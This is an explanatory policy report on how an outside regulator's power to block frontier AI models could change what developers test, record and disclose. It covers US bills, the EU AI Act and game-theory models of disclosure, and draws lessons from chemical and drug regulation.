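# How an External Veto Could Change What AI Developers Test, Record and Disclose

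## What is an external veto, and what must the reviewer be told?

An external veto over artificial intelligence (AI) is the power of a body outside an AI company to stop or delay the training, internal use or public release of one of the company's models. The European Union has had such a power over general-purpose models since August 2026, and several bills before Congress would create one in the United States.

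The outside body, or reviewer, depends on the company for most of what it knows. By the time the reviewer sees a new model, the company's staff have worked with it for months. They chose and ran the tests, argued over the results and remember what went wrong. Their employer may also lose money for every week the model stays off the market. A power to block release therefore gives the company a reason to share less information, or less of the awkward information, than it would with a reviewer who could only advise. But it can also give the company good reason to test thoroughly and show the results, because it cannot sell the model until the reviewer is satisfied. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the details of the rules and on how a company comes to know that a model is dangerous.

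### Frontier developers and their frameworks

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Lawmakers disagree about where the frontier begins. S.2938, a 2025 Senate bill, sets the line at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, according to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a summary by the bill tracker Legisletter. A House draft that Cybersecurity Dive described in June 2026 sets the line for large developers at $500 million in annual revenue. S.5061, a Senate bill from July 2026, defines the frontier by ability instead. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a model would count if it "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks. Unlike revenue, a dangerous ability has to be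 found by testing, so under a definition like this one, the reviewer's right to examine a model at all may depend on test results.

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules for testing their own models and acting on the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

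Most frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is typical. A model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

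Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to build a weapon or break into a computer network. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out the model's best performance. A model that has the ability may still fail a task because the prompt was clumsy, because the testers gave it no search tool or only one attempt, or because its training makes it refuse. An attacker with time and money would work around these obstacles, so a test with poor elicitation understates the danger. METR found a stated intention to elicit full capabilities in seven of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting release in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

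In each of these documents, the developer judges its own evidence. An external veto gives the final judgment to someone else, but the developer still does all the earlier work unless the law provides otherwise.

### From a test to a decision

A lot happens before that last judgment. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model has crossed a biology threshold like OpenAI's.

Staff begin by choosing a test. They could have biology experts write long-form questions and compare the model's answers with those of human specialists. They could also run an uplift trial, in which novices attempt a task with and without the model's help, or use a public benchmark, which is cheap and quick. (METR notes that Anthropic used both novice trials and a public benchmark on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model.) In the example, they pick the expert questions and decide that a score of 65 percent, the specialists'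 average, will count as crossing the line. The reviewer will later learn which test they picked, but only the developer knows which tests staff considered and dropped, and whether a quick pilot of one of them gave alarming results.

When the testers first run the test, the model scores 52. They then improve the prompts, add a search tool, allow several attempts at each question and switch to a copy of the model without its trained refusals. After a week it scores 64. One engineer thinks another week would take it past 65, but the schedule doesn't allow it. The external reviewer will receive the final score, but won't learn about the rise from 52 to 64, the abandoned attempts or the engineer's hunch unless someone passes them on.

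The computers log the scores, but people's interpretations of them may be recorded in memos or chat messages, or not at all. The engineer might write the hunch down in a message to a manager or just mention it over lunch. If nobody writes it down, even a reviewer with a legal right to every document won't find it there.

Whoever writes the report can truthfully describe the same result as "The model scored below the expert baseline" or as "the model came within a point of the expert baseline and was still improving when testing stopped." Such close calls do occur. OpenAI judged versions of its deep research system, before it added safeguards, to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Thresholds often leave room for either wording. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds in its framework because they offer "important flexibility" while the science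 is young. That is a fair reason, but such thresholds also leave the description of a borderline result largely to the company.

The decision comes last. Managers consider the report alongside information a reviewer may never see, such as the launch date, customer contracts and how much the company's own staff already rely on the model. The reviewer, if there is one, bases its decision on the report and whatever else it has managed to obtain.

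To judge this result well, the reviewer would need to know about the score of 64, how it was reached, the dropped tests and the engineer's hunch. It could demand the score and the logs, but it would be unlikely to ask about a hunch it didn't know existed. Candor here means telling the reviewer what one knows, including anything unfavorable and anything the reviewer didn't ask for.

Handing over the model is only a partial substitute. Under S.5061, as King & Spalding describe it, developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), along with the configuration files and software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The agency could ask the model the same biology questions, but it would start without the week of learning that raised the score, and might well get a result nearer 52 than 64.

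### The four feared responses

People who worry about a veto's side effects have four responses in mind, each at a different stage between test and decision.

| Feared response | Where it happens | In the example | What reaches the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing less | Choice of test, and the run | Staff skip the novice trial, or stop work at 52 | A genuine score that understates the model |
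| Recording less | Internal record | The engineer shares the hunch aloud and never writes it | A tidy file with no doubts in it |
| Favorable reporting | Report | The author leaves out that the score was still rising | A true sentence that misleads |
| Moving decisions upstream | Before the reviewer may look or act | Managers put the model to work inside the company, or sign launch contracts, before review begins | A choice that has become expensive to reverse |

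None of the four requires a lie, which is partly why they are hard to police. Each can also happen for innocent reasons. Novice trials are slow and costly, engineers routinely talk without taking minutes, every summary leaves something out, and companies make plans before their products are finished. A reviewer who receives a thin file cannot tell from the file alone whether the veto made it thin. Showing that it did would require comparing how firms behave with and without a binding reviewer.

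The responses can also reinforce one another. If staff never run the novice trial, they have no result to record or report favorably, and everyone can be honest about the little they know. Even a strict rule against false statements therefore addresses only part of the problem.

### Veto, access, audit and advice

Public debate often conflates several kinds of outside review. Access is the right to examine or run a model. An audit checks a company's conduct against a standard, which may be the company's own. Advice is a recommendation that the company may ignore. A veto is the power to stop the company from going ahead with what it proposes.

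S.5061 would give the NSA access to test a developer's model and share guidance to "inform voluntary vendor actions". The developer could release the model without approval and without making any of the suggested fixes. A developer that refused access would have to pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available without the NSA's guidance, but the bill itself would impose no penalty if the tests found a problem.

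The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would give the powers to audit and to veto to different bodies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill, explains that licensed private organizations would judge whether a developer's framework is adequate, and a third-party auditor would certify that the developer follows it. The Department of Commerce would step in only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, so an auditor's finding of fault would not by itself stop anything. Even so, a developer who expects the auditor's findings to reach the department may be as guarded with the auditor as with the department, because the incentive to hold back comes from what the information could lead to, regardless of who asks for it.

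Vetoes also differ in what happens by default. In a licensing system, a model stays off the market until the reviewer approves it. Under a power to block, the model goes out unless the reviewer finds grounds to stop it. The difference matters most where evidence is missing. Under licensing, a developer that has not run a test may have to run it before releasing the model. Under a blocking power, the same gap may help the developer, since the reviewer has less to object to. Each system therefore has a missing-evidence rule, which determines what happens to an untested model, even if the drafters never wrote one down. King & Spalding point out that S.5061 does not make release depend on the NSA finishing its tests and does not specify what happens if the 21 days run out first. In practice, the developer could then release the model.

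S.2938 would bar a developer from deploying an advanced model unless it takes part in a Department of Energy testing program and supplies what the department requests, including code, training data and weights. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. In Legisletter's summary, the ban applies to developers that fail to comply with the program, and there is no requirement that a model get a good test result before release. As summarized, then, it is not a licensing bill, although the department would have to send Congress recommendations on standards or licensing within 360 days.

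### Who can block a model as of December 2026

No US federal law requires a developer to get approval before it releases a model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, instead invites developers to voluntarily submit covered models for government cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release. The detailed framework for these reviews was still confidential in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it. Outsiders therefore had no official text showing what a participating company must tell the government.

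The arrangement may not be fully voluntary in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford remark in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. The government also has other powers over developers. In June 2026, Anthropic took two models offline to comply with an export-control directive, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

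The White House accord of September 2026 provides for external auditors but gives them no veto. Six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have since accepted dates, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Because each company hires its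 own auditor, the accord will yield some evidence of how much companies tell an outsider who has no veto.

State laws go further on disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the statutes in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They require developers to disclose some information to the public and the authorities, which is different from requiring them to ask permission.

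Congress has considered many proposals but has not passed a law. Rozen (2026) reported on September 11, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that Senate negotiators had discussed a power to block models that the government deems unsafe, with a right for companies to challenge the decision in federal court. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by September 29. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, told them that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. S.2938 went to the same committee in September 2025, and Legisletter lists no action on it since. King & Spalding thought S.5061 unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends. Bills that have not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and must be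 reintroduced.

The newest proposals are stronger. Hashim and colleagues compare three, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a true licensing bill that would require approval before release. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used internally or released publicly, and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Covering internal use would close one route by which a company could move a decision ahead of the review. However, most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Anthropic has offered its own draft with a much higher bar. The headline of Tom's Hardware's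 *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* puts the trigger at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damages.

The European Commission already has a binding power. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make any commitments the provider offers there binding. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on August 2, 2026.

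The European system includes a power to block a model but no approval stage before release. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable models, to evaluate them and document their adversarial testing. Together, these powers and duties cover much of the path from test to decision, including false reports and required tests that nobody ran. An engineer's hunch would still be very hard to uncover if nobody wrote it down and nobody thought to ask about it.

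## Why might a veto make a developer less candid?

Under a veto, a developer that sincerely wants to avoid releasing dangerous models can still benefit from knowing less about them. A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows how. Other numbers would give other results, but the calculation helps distinguish the kinds of veto that discourage testing from those that don't.

### The price of a bad result

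Suppose a developer has a model that will be worth 100 to it on release. The model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model would cost the developer 50 in lawsuits, lost customers and hurried repairs. A perfect test costs 2, and fixing a danger it finds costs 30.

Without a veto, a developer that doesn't test can expect 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 90. A developer that tests loses 2 every time and another 30 in the one case out of five where it finds and fixes a danger, so it can expect 100 − 2 − 0.2 × 30 = 92. The developer is therefore slightly better off testing, and it fixes what it finds because a fix reduces its payoff by 30, compared with 50 for a dangerous release.

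Now suppose a reviewer sees the result of any test and vetoes a model that fails. A vetoed project is worth only 10 to the developer. Testing has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 80. Not testing still has an expected value of 90, because a reviewer with no evidence has no grounds to object. If the test is optional, the developer skips it, and one time in five it releases a model with a danger that it would have found and fixed without the veto.

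This depends on how much value the veto destroys. A developer that could make its fix after the veto and then release the model would keep 70 instead of 10, and testing would be worth 92 again. If a veto leaves the developer with V, testing is worth 78 + 0.2V, which is more than 90 when V is above 60. So a veto that in effect orders a repair need not discourage testing. A veto discourages testing when it ends the project or delays it until competitors have overtaken it.

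The reviewer might respond with a stricter missing-evidence rule that blocks the release of any untested model. An untested model would then be worth nothing, so the developer would test, but it could still choose the test. Suppose every test costs the same 2 and never raises a false alarm, but tests differ in the share q of dangerous models they catch. A dangerous model leaves the developer with 10 if the test catches it and with 100 − 50 = 50 if the test misses it. The developer's expected payoff is therefore 80 + 0.2 × [10q + 50(1 − q)] − 2, which simplifies to 88 − 8q. This is 80 with a perfect test, 84 with a test that catches half of the dangerous models, and almost 88 with one that catches almost none, so the developer does better with a weaker test. With a biology evaluation, it could lower q without picking a bad test, by cutting the elicitation short.

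The developer can also satisfy the rule by testing privately, fixing whatever it finds, and only then running the official test. This is better for the public, which gets a safe model. The developer pays for two tests and, one time in five, for a fix that costs m, so its expected payoff is 100 − 4 − 0.2m = 96 − 0.2m. At the original fix cost of 30, this comes to 90, which is more than it can expect from even the weakest official test, as is true for any m below 40. But the reviewer sees only a clean result and doesn't learn about the earlier danger unless somebody mentions it. That could matter later if the fix turns out to be superficial or if the next model has the same fault.

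Some dangers have no easy fix. A model's skill at biology, for example, may be hard to separate from the knowledge that makes it useful to doctors. In such cases the reviewer can discourage weak testing directly by imposing an extra penalty on the developer for any danger its test missed. A penalty of 40 lowers the value of a missed danger from 50 to 10, the same as a veto, so the developer no longer gains from weak testing. Any higher penalty makes the strong test strictly better. The 40 is an expected penalty, so if the authorities can prove only one missed danger in four, the penalty for each proven case has to be 160.

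The 50 in this example covers only the developer's own losses. Harm to everyone else could be many times greater, so a veto might be well worth having if the tests behind it were good. The example also leaves out professional pride, conscience and the fear of a leak, which all lead real staff to test better than 88 − 8q implies.

### Why reports become vague

In the example, the reviewer could read the test result directly, but reviewers will often have little more than the developer's word. A developer that knows its model is dangerous gets 50 if it releases the model and 10 if the reviewer vetoes it. It would therefore say the model is safe, as would a developer whose model is safe, so the reviewer would learn nothing from the claim.

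When interests are closer, what one side tells the other can convey some information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied how much an informed sender reveals to a receiver who must act, when the sender can say anything without penalty but can't prove any of it. They found that the sender never gives an exact report and in effect tells the receiver only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

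In an adapted version of their best-known example, a model's true safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows it. The reviewer decides how freely the developer may release the model, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (no restrictions), and wants this level to equal the true safety. The developer wants it to be higher than the true safety by an amount b. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the level the reviewer chooses and the level that side wants.

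If the reviewer believed exact numbers, a developer whose model had a safety of 0.5 would report 0.5 + b. The reviewer would know this and discount the report, and the developer would exaggerate further. Ranges avoid the problem because a developer can't exaggerate slightly: it has to jump to the next range up, which may bring a more generous decision than it wants. For this to work, a developer whose model sits exactly on the line between two ranges must be indifferent between them. That condition makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b. Since all the ranges have to fit between 0 and 1, the number of distinct messages, N, must satisfy

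2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.05, the developer can send at most three distinct messages, divided at about 0.13 and 0.47. With b = 0.2, it can send at most two, divided at 0.1, so one covers the worst tenth of models and the other covers the rest. Once b reaches 0.25, the developer can send only one message, and the reviewer learns nothing from it.

The lengths of the ranges matter as much as their number. A developer with a modest bias can credibly admit that a model is terrible, because no one would say so falsely. But it gives every model from 0.47 to 1 the same reassuring description, so a reviewer can't use that description to tell a borderline model from an excellent one. Crawford and Sobel also showed that communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori,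 2021) corrected mistakes in the original proof, and the central theorem still stands.

A developer that makes its own decision has little to gain by misleading an adviser. Once the adviser has a veto, what the developer says can change the outcome, which gives it an incentive to be vague. The theory describes a worst case, though, because a real regulator can demand logs, question staff and fine liars. It also assumes that the decision can be slightly more or less strict. If a reviewer can only approve or block a release, the developer has at most two messages worth sending, so a reviewer that can also attach conditions may learn more.

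Company boards face a related problem. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) analyses boards that both advise and monitor the chief executive. A chief executive who tells the board more gets better advice, but also makes it easier for the board to interfere. The tougher the board, the more reason the chief executive has to withhold information, so shareholders can be better off with a friendly one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) describes a later theory with a similar pattern, which predicts friendly boards where the chief executive starts with a large information advantage and slightly hostile boards where it is small.

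Frontier developers' very large information advantage is a weaker argument for a friendly public reviewer than for a friendly board. A board acts for shareholders, who can accept some bad projects in return for good advice on the others, whereas a public reviewer acts for people outside the company, who may bear the harm and see none of the profit. The comparison with boards is more useful for understanding the value of advice. A developer that wants good security guidance from the NSA under S.5061 has a reason to speak openly. If the agency could also block the release, the developer would have to weigh that guidance against the risk of being blocked.

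### When silence counts as bad news

Another body of theory leads to almost the opposite conclusion. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts two approaches. In Crawford and Sobel's, people can lie without penalty and cannot prove what they say. In the approach Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom took in separate 1981 papers, people can withhold evidence but cannot lie, so listeners can infer from silence that the evidence is unfavorable.

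Suppose the risks of firms' products are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each firm knows its own risk and can prove it. If every firm disclosed nothing, customers would assume the average risk, 50. Any firm with a risk below 50 would then gain by showing its evidence. The firms still silent would have an average risk of 75, so those below 75 would disclose too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until customers assume the worst about any silent firm, and only the firm with the highest risk has no reason to disclose.

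Applied to AI, the argument supports a veto. A reviewer that won't approve a model without convincing evidence can treat any gap in the evidence as a sign of bad results, so a developer with good results will fill the gaps without being ordered to.

The argument depends on several conditions, some of which may not hold for a reviewer of frontier models. The developer must be able to prove its claims without much expense or effort, and be unable to fake the proof. Both sides must agree on what counts as a good result. The reviewer must be suspicious enough to assume the worst and have the legal power to act on that suspicion, which a veto alone may not provide. Hotz and Xiao also show that even a firm with a high-quality product may stay silent when disclosure is free, if informing customers would set off a price war.

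The condition most at risk is that the reviewer knows the developer has the evidence. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) explain in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that when some firms have never tested their products, customers can't tell an ignorant firm from one that is hiding something. Because the ignorant firms are only average in risk, silence looks less damning, and firms with bad results can "ride on the coattails" of those that know nothing.

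Even a small share of untested firms lets many tested firms conceal high risks. If risks are again spread evenly from 0 to 100 and half of the firms have not tested, the unraveling stops early. Tested firms with a risk above about 59 stay silent, and they make up 41 percent of all tested firms. If only a tenth of firms have not tested, tested firms with a risk above about 76 still stay silent, and they make up almost a quarter of all tested firms.

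When a file contains no novice trial, a reviewer of AI models can't tell whether the developer never ran one or ran one and hid the result. If the reviewer could reliably find out which tests the developer had run, it could treat a missing result as a bad result and leave the developer to disprove it.

### Choosing not to know

A legal duty to disclose test results can prevent concealment but also remove the reason to test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, describe the paradox that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Without a duty, customers suspect a silent seller of hiding bad results. The seller can't prove that it has no results, so it may as well test and show them. If the authorities enforce a duty to disclose, customers know that a silent seller has no results to hide. They then assume its product is average,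 which the seller can accept.

Matthews and Postlewaite assumed that testing is free. Polinsky and Shavell show that when testing is costly, more firms test if disclosure is voluntary. A firm that tests can keep quiet about a bad result, and a firm that doesn't test is suspected of hiding one. A duty to disclose forces firms that test to reveal bad results and frees firms that don't test from suspicion, so firms gain less from testing. Polinsky and Shavell found that either system can serve the public better, and they found no simple rule for telling which.

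The theory's case for voluntary disclosure applies poorly to dangerous AI models. It depends on more firms testing, finding that their products are safe, and telling customers, who then buy products they would have wrongly avoided. A reviewer looking for dangers needs the unfavorable test results, which firms keep to themselves under a voluntary system. On the other hand, the theory assumes that firms cannot repair a product after testing it. In the worked example, repair was the only purpose of testing, so a disclosure duty that deterred the test would prevent the repair too.

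Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would do no harm if the government could perfectly control how much firms test. In practice, rules on testing are narrow. American regulations require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test fire resistance for 30 minutes but not the toxicity of the smoke. An AI testing rule would probably have similar gaps, and a developer would know exactly where they were.

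The other remedy is strict liability, under which a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers no longer need to know the risk, because they will be compensated, and the firm wants to know it so that it can set its price. Similarly, in the worked example, if a dangerous release costs the developer 100 instead of 50, not testing yields only 80, the same as testing under the harsh veto, and any higher cost makes testing the better choice. But strict liability works only to the extent that the firm can pay, and the harm from a large enough catastrophe would exceed what any company is worth.

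A reviewer who receives a vague report should also consider that the developer may have chosen not to learn more. *Strategic Information Transmission* takes the sender's knowledge as given, but knowledge costs money. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018), a sender has no reason to pay for details it intends to withhold, because a rougher study would get it the same result for less. If a rougher study is cheaper and always available, the sender reports everything it knows. So a developer might hand over a complete and truthful file about a rough set of tests, and an investigation into whether it had concealed anything would find nothing.

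The decision to learn can affect control as well as money. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide from actual control over the decision. A boss with the right to decide but little knowledge will usually approve whatever a well-informed subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate actual control. But with probability E, the boss learns the facts independently, overrules the subordinate and chooses a different project. The subordinate therefore benefits from their effort only in the remaining share of cases, 1 − E. A boss who is well informed half of the time halves the reward for the subordinate's initiative.

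A reviewer with a veto and no expertise would be like the ignorant boss and would approve most of what it received. Expertise would give it real control but somewhat reduce the developer's own initiative. The comparison is imperfect because Aghion and Tirole's subordinate looks for good projects to propose, which resembles a developer inventing new safeguards more than one looking for faults in its own model. Aghion and Tirole also found that being under a boss's authority makes subordinates share less if their goals are far from the boss's, because they fear the boss will use the information against them. It may make them share more if the goals are close enough.

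The paper lists several things that restore a subordinate's initiative even while the boss keeps the right to decide. One is the boss's reputation for intervening only in important matters. A reviewer that blocked models over trivial faults would lose this reputation, and developers would then have a reason to hide them.

### Research before approval

The theories so far mostly concern a single test or report. Real developers test in stages and decide along the way whether to continue. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies a firm that pays for research as it goes and needs a reviewer's approval to sell its product. The firm and the reviewer begin with the same estimate of the chance that the product is good and revise it as results come in. The firm wants approval whether the product is good or bad. It stops when the estimate rises to the reviewer's standard,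 or when it falls so low that more research isn't worth the money.

When a reviewer raises the standard for approval, a firm with promising results has to test for longer to meet it, while a firm with disappointing results gives up sooner because the standard is now too far away. The reviewer doesn't pay for the research, so it would like the firm with disappointing results to continue. It can get the firm to do so by promising in advance to apply a more lenient standard than it would insist on once the application arrived. Both gain, because the firm is more likely to be approved and the reviewer gets more evidence.

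Henry and Ottaviani also compared this arrangement with weaker review, in which the firm applies once and the reviewer must decide on the evidence submitted. If research is free and delay does no harm, a reviewer with a firm, published standard produces the best result for society. If research is expensive or delay is harmful, weaker review can be better, because a demanding reviewer leads firms to abandon too many good products. This harm differs from the one in the worked example, where the developer skipped an optional test and released the model anyway. In Henry and Ottaviani's analysis, an abandoned product never reaches the market, so some people lose a good product but no one is exposed to a dangerous one that the firm had stopped testing.

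Henry and Ottaviani's theory describes licensing and is fairly favorable to it, provided that the reviewer can see the research. They assume that the firm publishes its results truthfully as they arrive. They note that the outcome would be the same if the firm saw the results privately but could prove them, as long as the reviewer could observe how long the research lasted. A reviewer that received only a final score of 64 on a biology test, with no record of the rising scores or of the day the work stopped, would not meet that condition.

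DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz also found in *Test Design* that simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers decide what information to provide. A public authority could improve the information that reaches buyers by raising the standard for a pass. For a frontier model, that would be a reason to set the passing threshold well below the level of real danger, so that a pass alone still gives the reviewer useful information.

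### From drug approval to frontier models

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask whether the theory of approval regulation fits frontier AI. They define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses this method to decide whether companies may sell new medicines. Carpenter and Ezell think the two powers strengthen each other. The agency can write detailed rules for trials because it needs the results to make its decision, and companies follow the rules because they need the approval.

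They take the optimistic side on the central question. A regulator usually demands stronger evidence than a company would want for itself, so companies have an incentive "to conduct more testing than they otherwise would". Companies also have an incentive to behave well over time. Drug companies earn most from their newest products and will need the agency's approval for the next one, so a reputation for honesty can bring faster decisions. The worked example doesn't include future submissions. A frontier developer that expects to submit a new model every few months might give up the small gain from a weak test to keep the reviewer's trust.

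The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes a similar point from history, citing the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The institute, which is critical of large AI companies, thinks regulation could do the same for opaque AI systems. It contrasts the power to keep a product off the market with fines, which rich technology companies can treat as an ordinary expense.

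The optimism depends on what the regulator can see. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the standard theories of approval, including Henry and Ottaviani's, assume the regulator sees every test a company runs. For drugs this is roughly true. A company must register the drug with the FDA before human trials, hospitals and outside scientists take part, and the agency follows the results at roughly the same time as the company. This system developed over decades alongside the medical professions, research funders and insurers, and was not the FDA's work alone.

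A frontier developer can test a model on its own computers with its own staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that developers have incentives to limit what they share, that their documentation is inconsistent, and that they may not document some internal tests at all. They write that a regulator might decide on partial information because it knows about the company but not all of its tests, sees every test of a model that someone later modifies, or never learns that the model exists. Bank supervision suggests how much monitoring might be needed. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners as of May 2022.

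Even a complete set of tests might not settle whether a model is safe. Drug regulators know many of the things that can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can use large trials to estimate how often they happen. Nobody has comparable figures for catastrophic harm from AI, and Carpenter and Ezell think this mismatch between AI and drugs may be the most important obstacle. It also weakens the argument from silence, because a reviewer that doesn't know what a good result looks like can't easily treat a missing result as bad.

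Drug companies don't always finish their tests either. To show how hard it is to enforce testing, Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 studies they had promised to carry out after approval. The figure also fits Carpenter and Ezell's theory, because the companies already had the approval they wanted.

They conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation of frontier models might not yet exist, but that governments could create them through experience with lighter rules and better tests. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favorable. It says approval regulation deserves serious consideration and lists steps governments should take before applying it to frontier models.

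The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes pre-release vetting, complains that in 2026 US officials evaluated models that were then held back and later released, without any public standard, so that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". Henry and Ottaviani's theory supports this particular complaint. A developer that doesn't know the standard can't judge whether another month of testing will be enough, and the reviewer loses the extra research that a clear promise would have encouraged.

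Carpenter and Ezell prefer gradual learning but acknowledge a weakness in it. American drug law began in 1906 with no veto over most medicines and acquired one only after disasters. They warn that with the most severe risks from AI, the first disaster may leave conditions that are hard to escape.

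## Do firms test less when a bad result can block them?

Chemical makers, drug companies and factory owners have worked under rules that changed the consequences of a bad test result. These cases give some idea of when firms stop looking for problems and what gets them to start again, though none exactly matches a veto over AI models.

### Chemicals

American law has long required chemical makers to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about any information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk, but it has seldom required them to look for such information. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that planned to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA and hand over any safety test results it had, but it usually did not have to run any tests. Before ordering tests, the agency usually had to find that the chemical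 might pose an unreasonable risk, which was difficult when nobody had tested it.

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) argued that companies under these rules could rationally choose not to find out whether their products were harmful. A company that reported a worrying study could expect a demand for more tests or long proceedings over whether to restrict its product, while the EPA would probably leave it alone if it had never looked. The figures Wagner collected fit this account. Through 1983, the EPA had required tests for only 4 percent of new chemicals, and only about 17 percent of companies' notices contained any information on long-term safety.

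Wagner put even more weight on the courts. People who develop cancer decades after exposure to a product must produce scientific research showing that it can cause their disease. They can rarely pay for this research, so a company that does no studies is usually safe from lawsuits. A company that studies its product and finds a risk has produced evidence for the people suing it. Some states protect companies whose testing was state of the art, but plaintiffs can often choose where to sue, and a company can't know in advance whether a jury will think its testing was good enough. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), Wagner later proposed liability rules that would make corporations rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know.

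A 1984 National Research Council survey, which Wagner relies on, shows how much testing varied between types of chemical. Its percentages are estimates from samples.

| Type of chemical | Approval needed before sale? | No toxicity information | Enough for a full health assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | Yes | 25% | 18% |
| Pesticides and their inert ingredients | Yes | 38% | 10% |
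| Food additives | Usually | 46% | 5% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | Usually not | 56% | 2% |
| Other commercial chemicals | No | 76–82% | None |

Companies knew most about the products they needed permission to sell. Approval may not be the only reason, because drugs and pesticides are meant to affect living things, and their makers would learn something about toxicity just by checking that they work. But the top two rows show much better testing than the bottom one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a veto generally discouraged firms from testing.

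In 2016, Congress changed what happens when the EPA lacks evidence about a new chemical. Before then, a company could start production 90 days after notifying the EPA unless the agency acted, so a lack of evidence favored the company. Now the EPA must make a finding on each new chemical before production begins. If it has too little information to judge the risk, it must issue an order that prohibits or restricts the chemical. It can also order tests in many cases without first finding that a chemical may be dangerous. But companies still don't have to submit a minimum set of tests with their notices, and chemicals already on the market can generally stay there while the EPA evaluates them.

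### Drugs for children

Drug companies test new drugs extensively in adults because the FDA won't let them sell the drugs otherwise. Historically, they seldom tested the same drugs in children. Only about 20 percent of the drugs prescribed for children had been tested in them, according to *How young can children reliably and validly self-report*, a paper on health questionnaires. Once the FDA has approved a drug for adults, doctors may also prescribe it to children, so a company could earn money from young patients without finding out what dose was safe for them. Recruiting children for trials is also hard, and the extra market is often small.

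The FDA's first attempt to change this, in 1994, resembled the chemical law. The agency told companies to survey their existing data and to seek a label change if the data supported one. *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations* reports that few well-designed studies followed.

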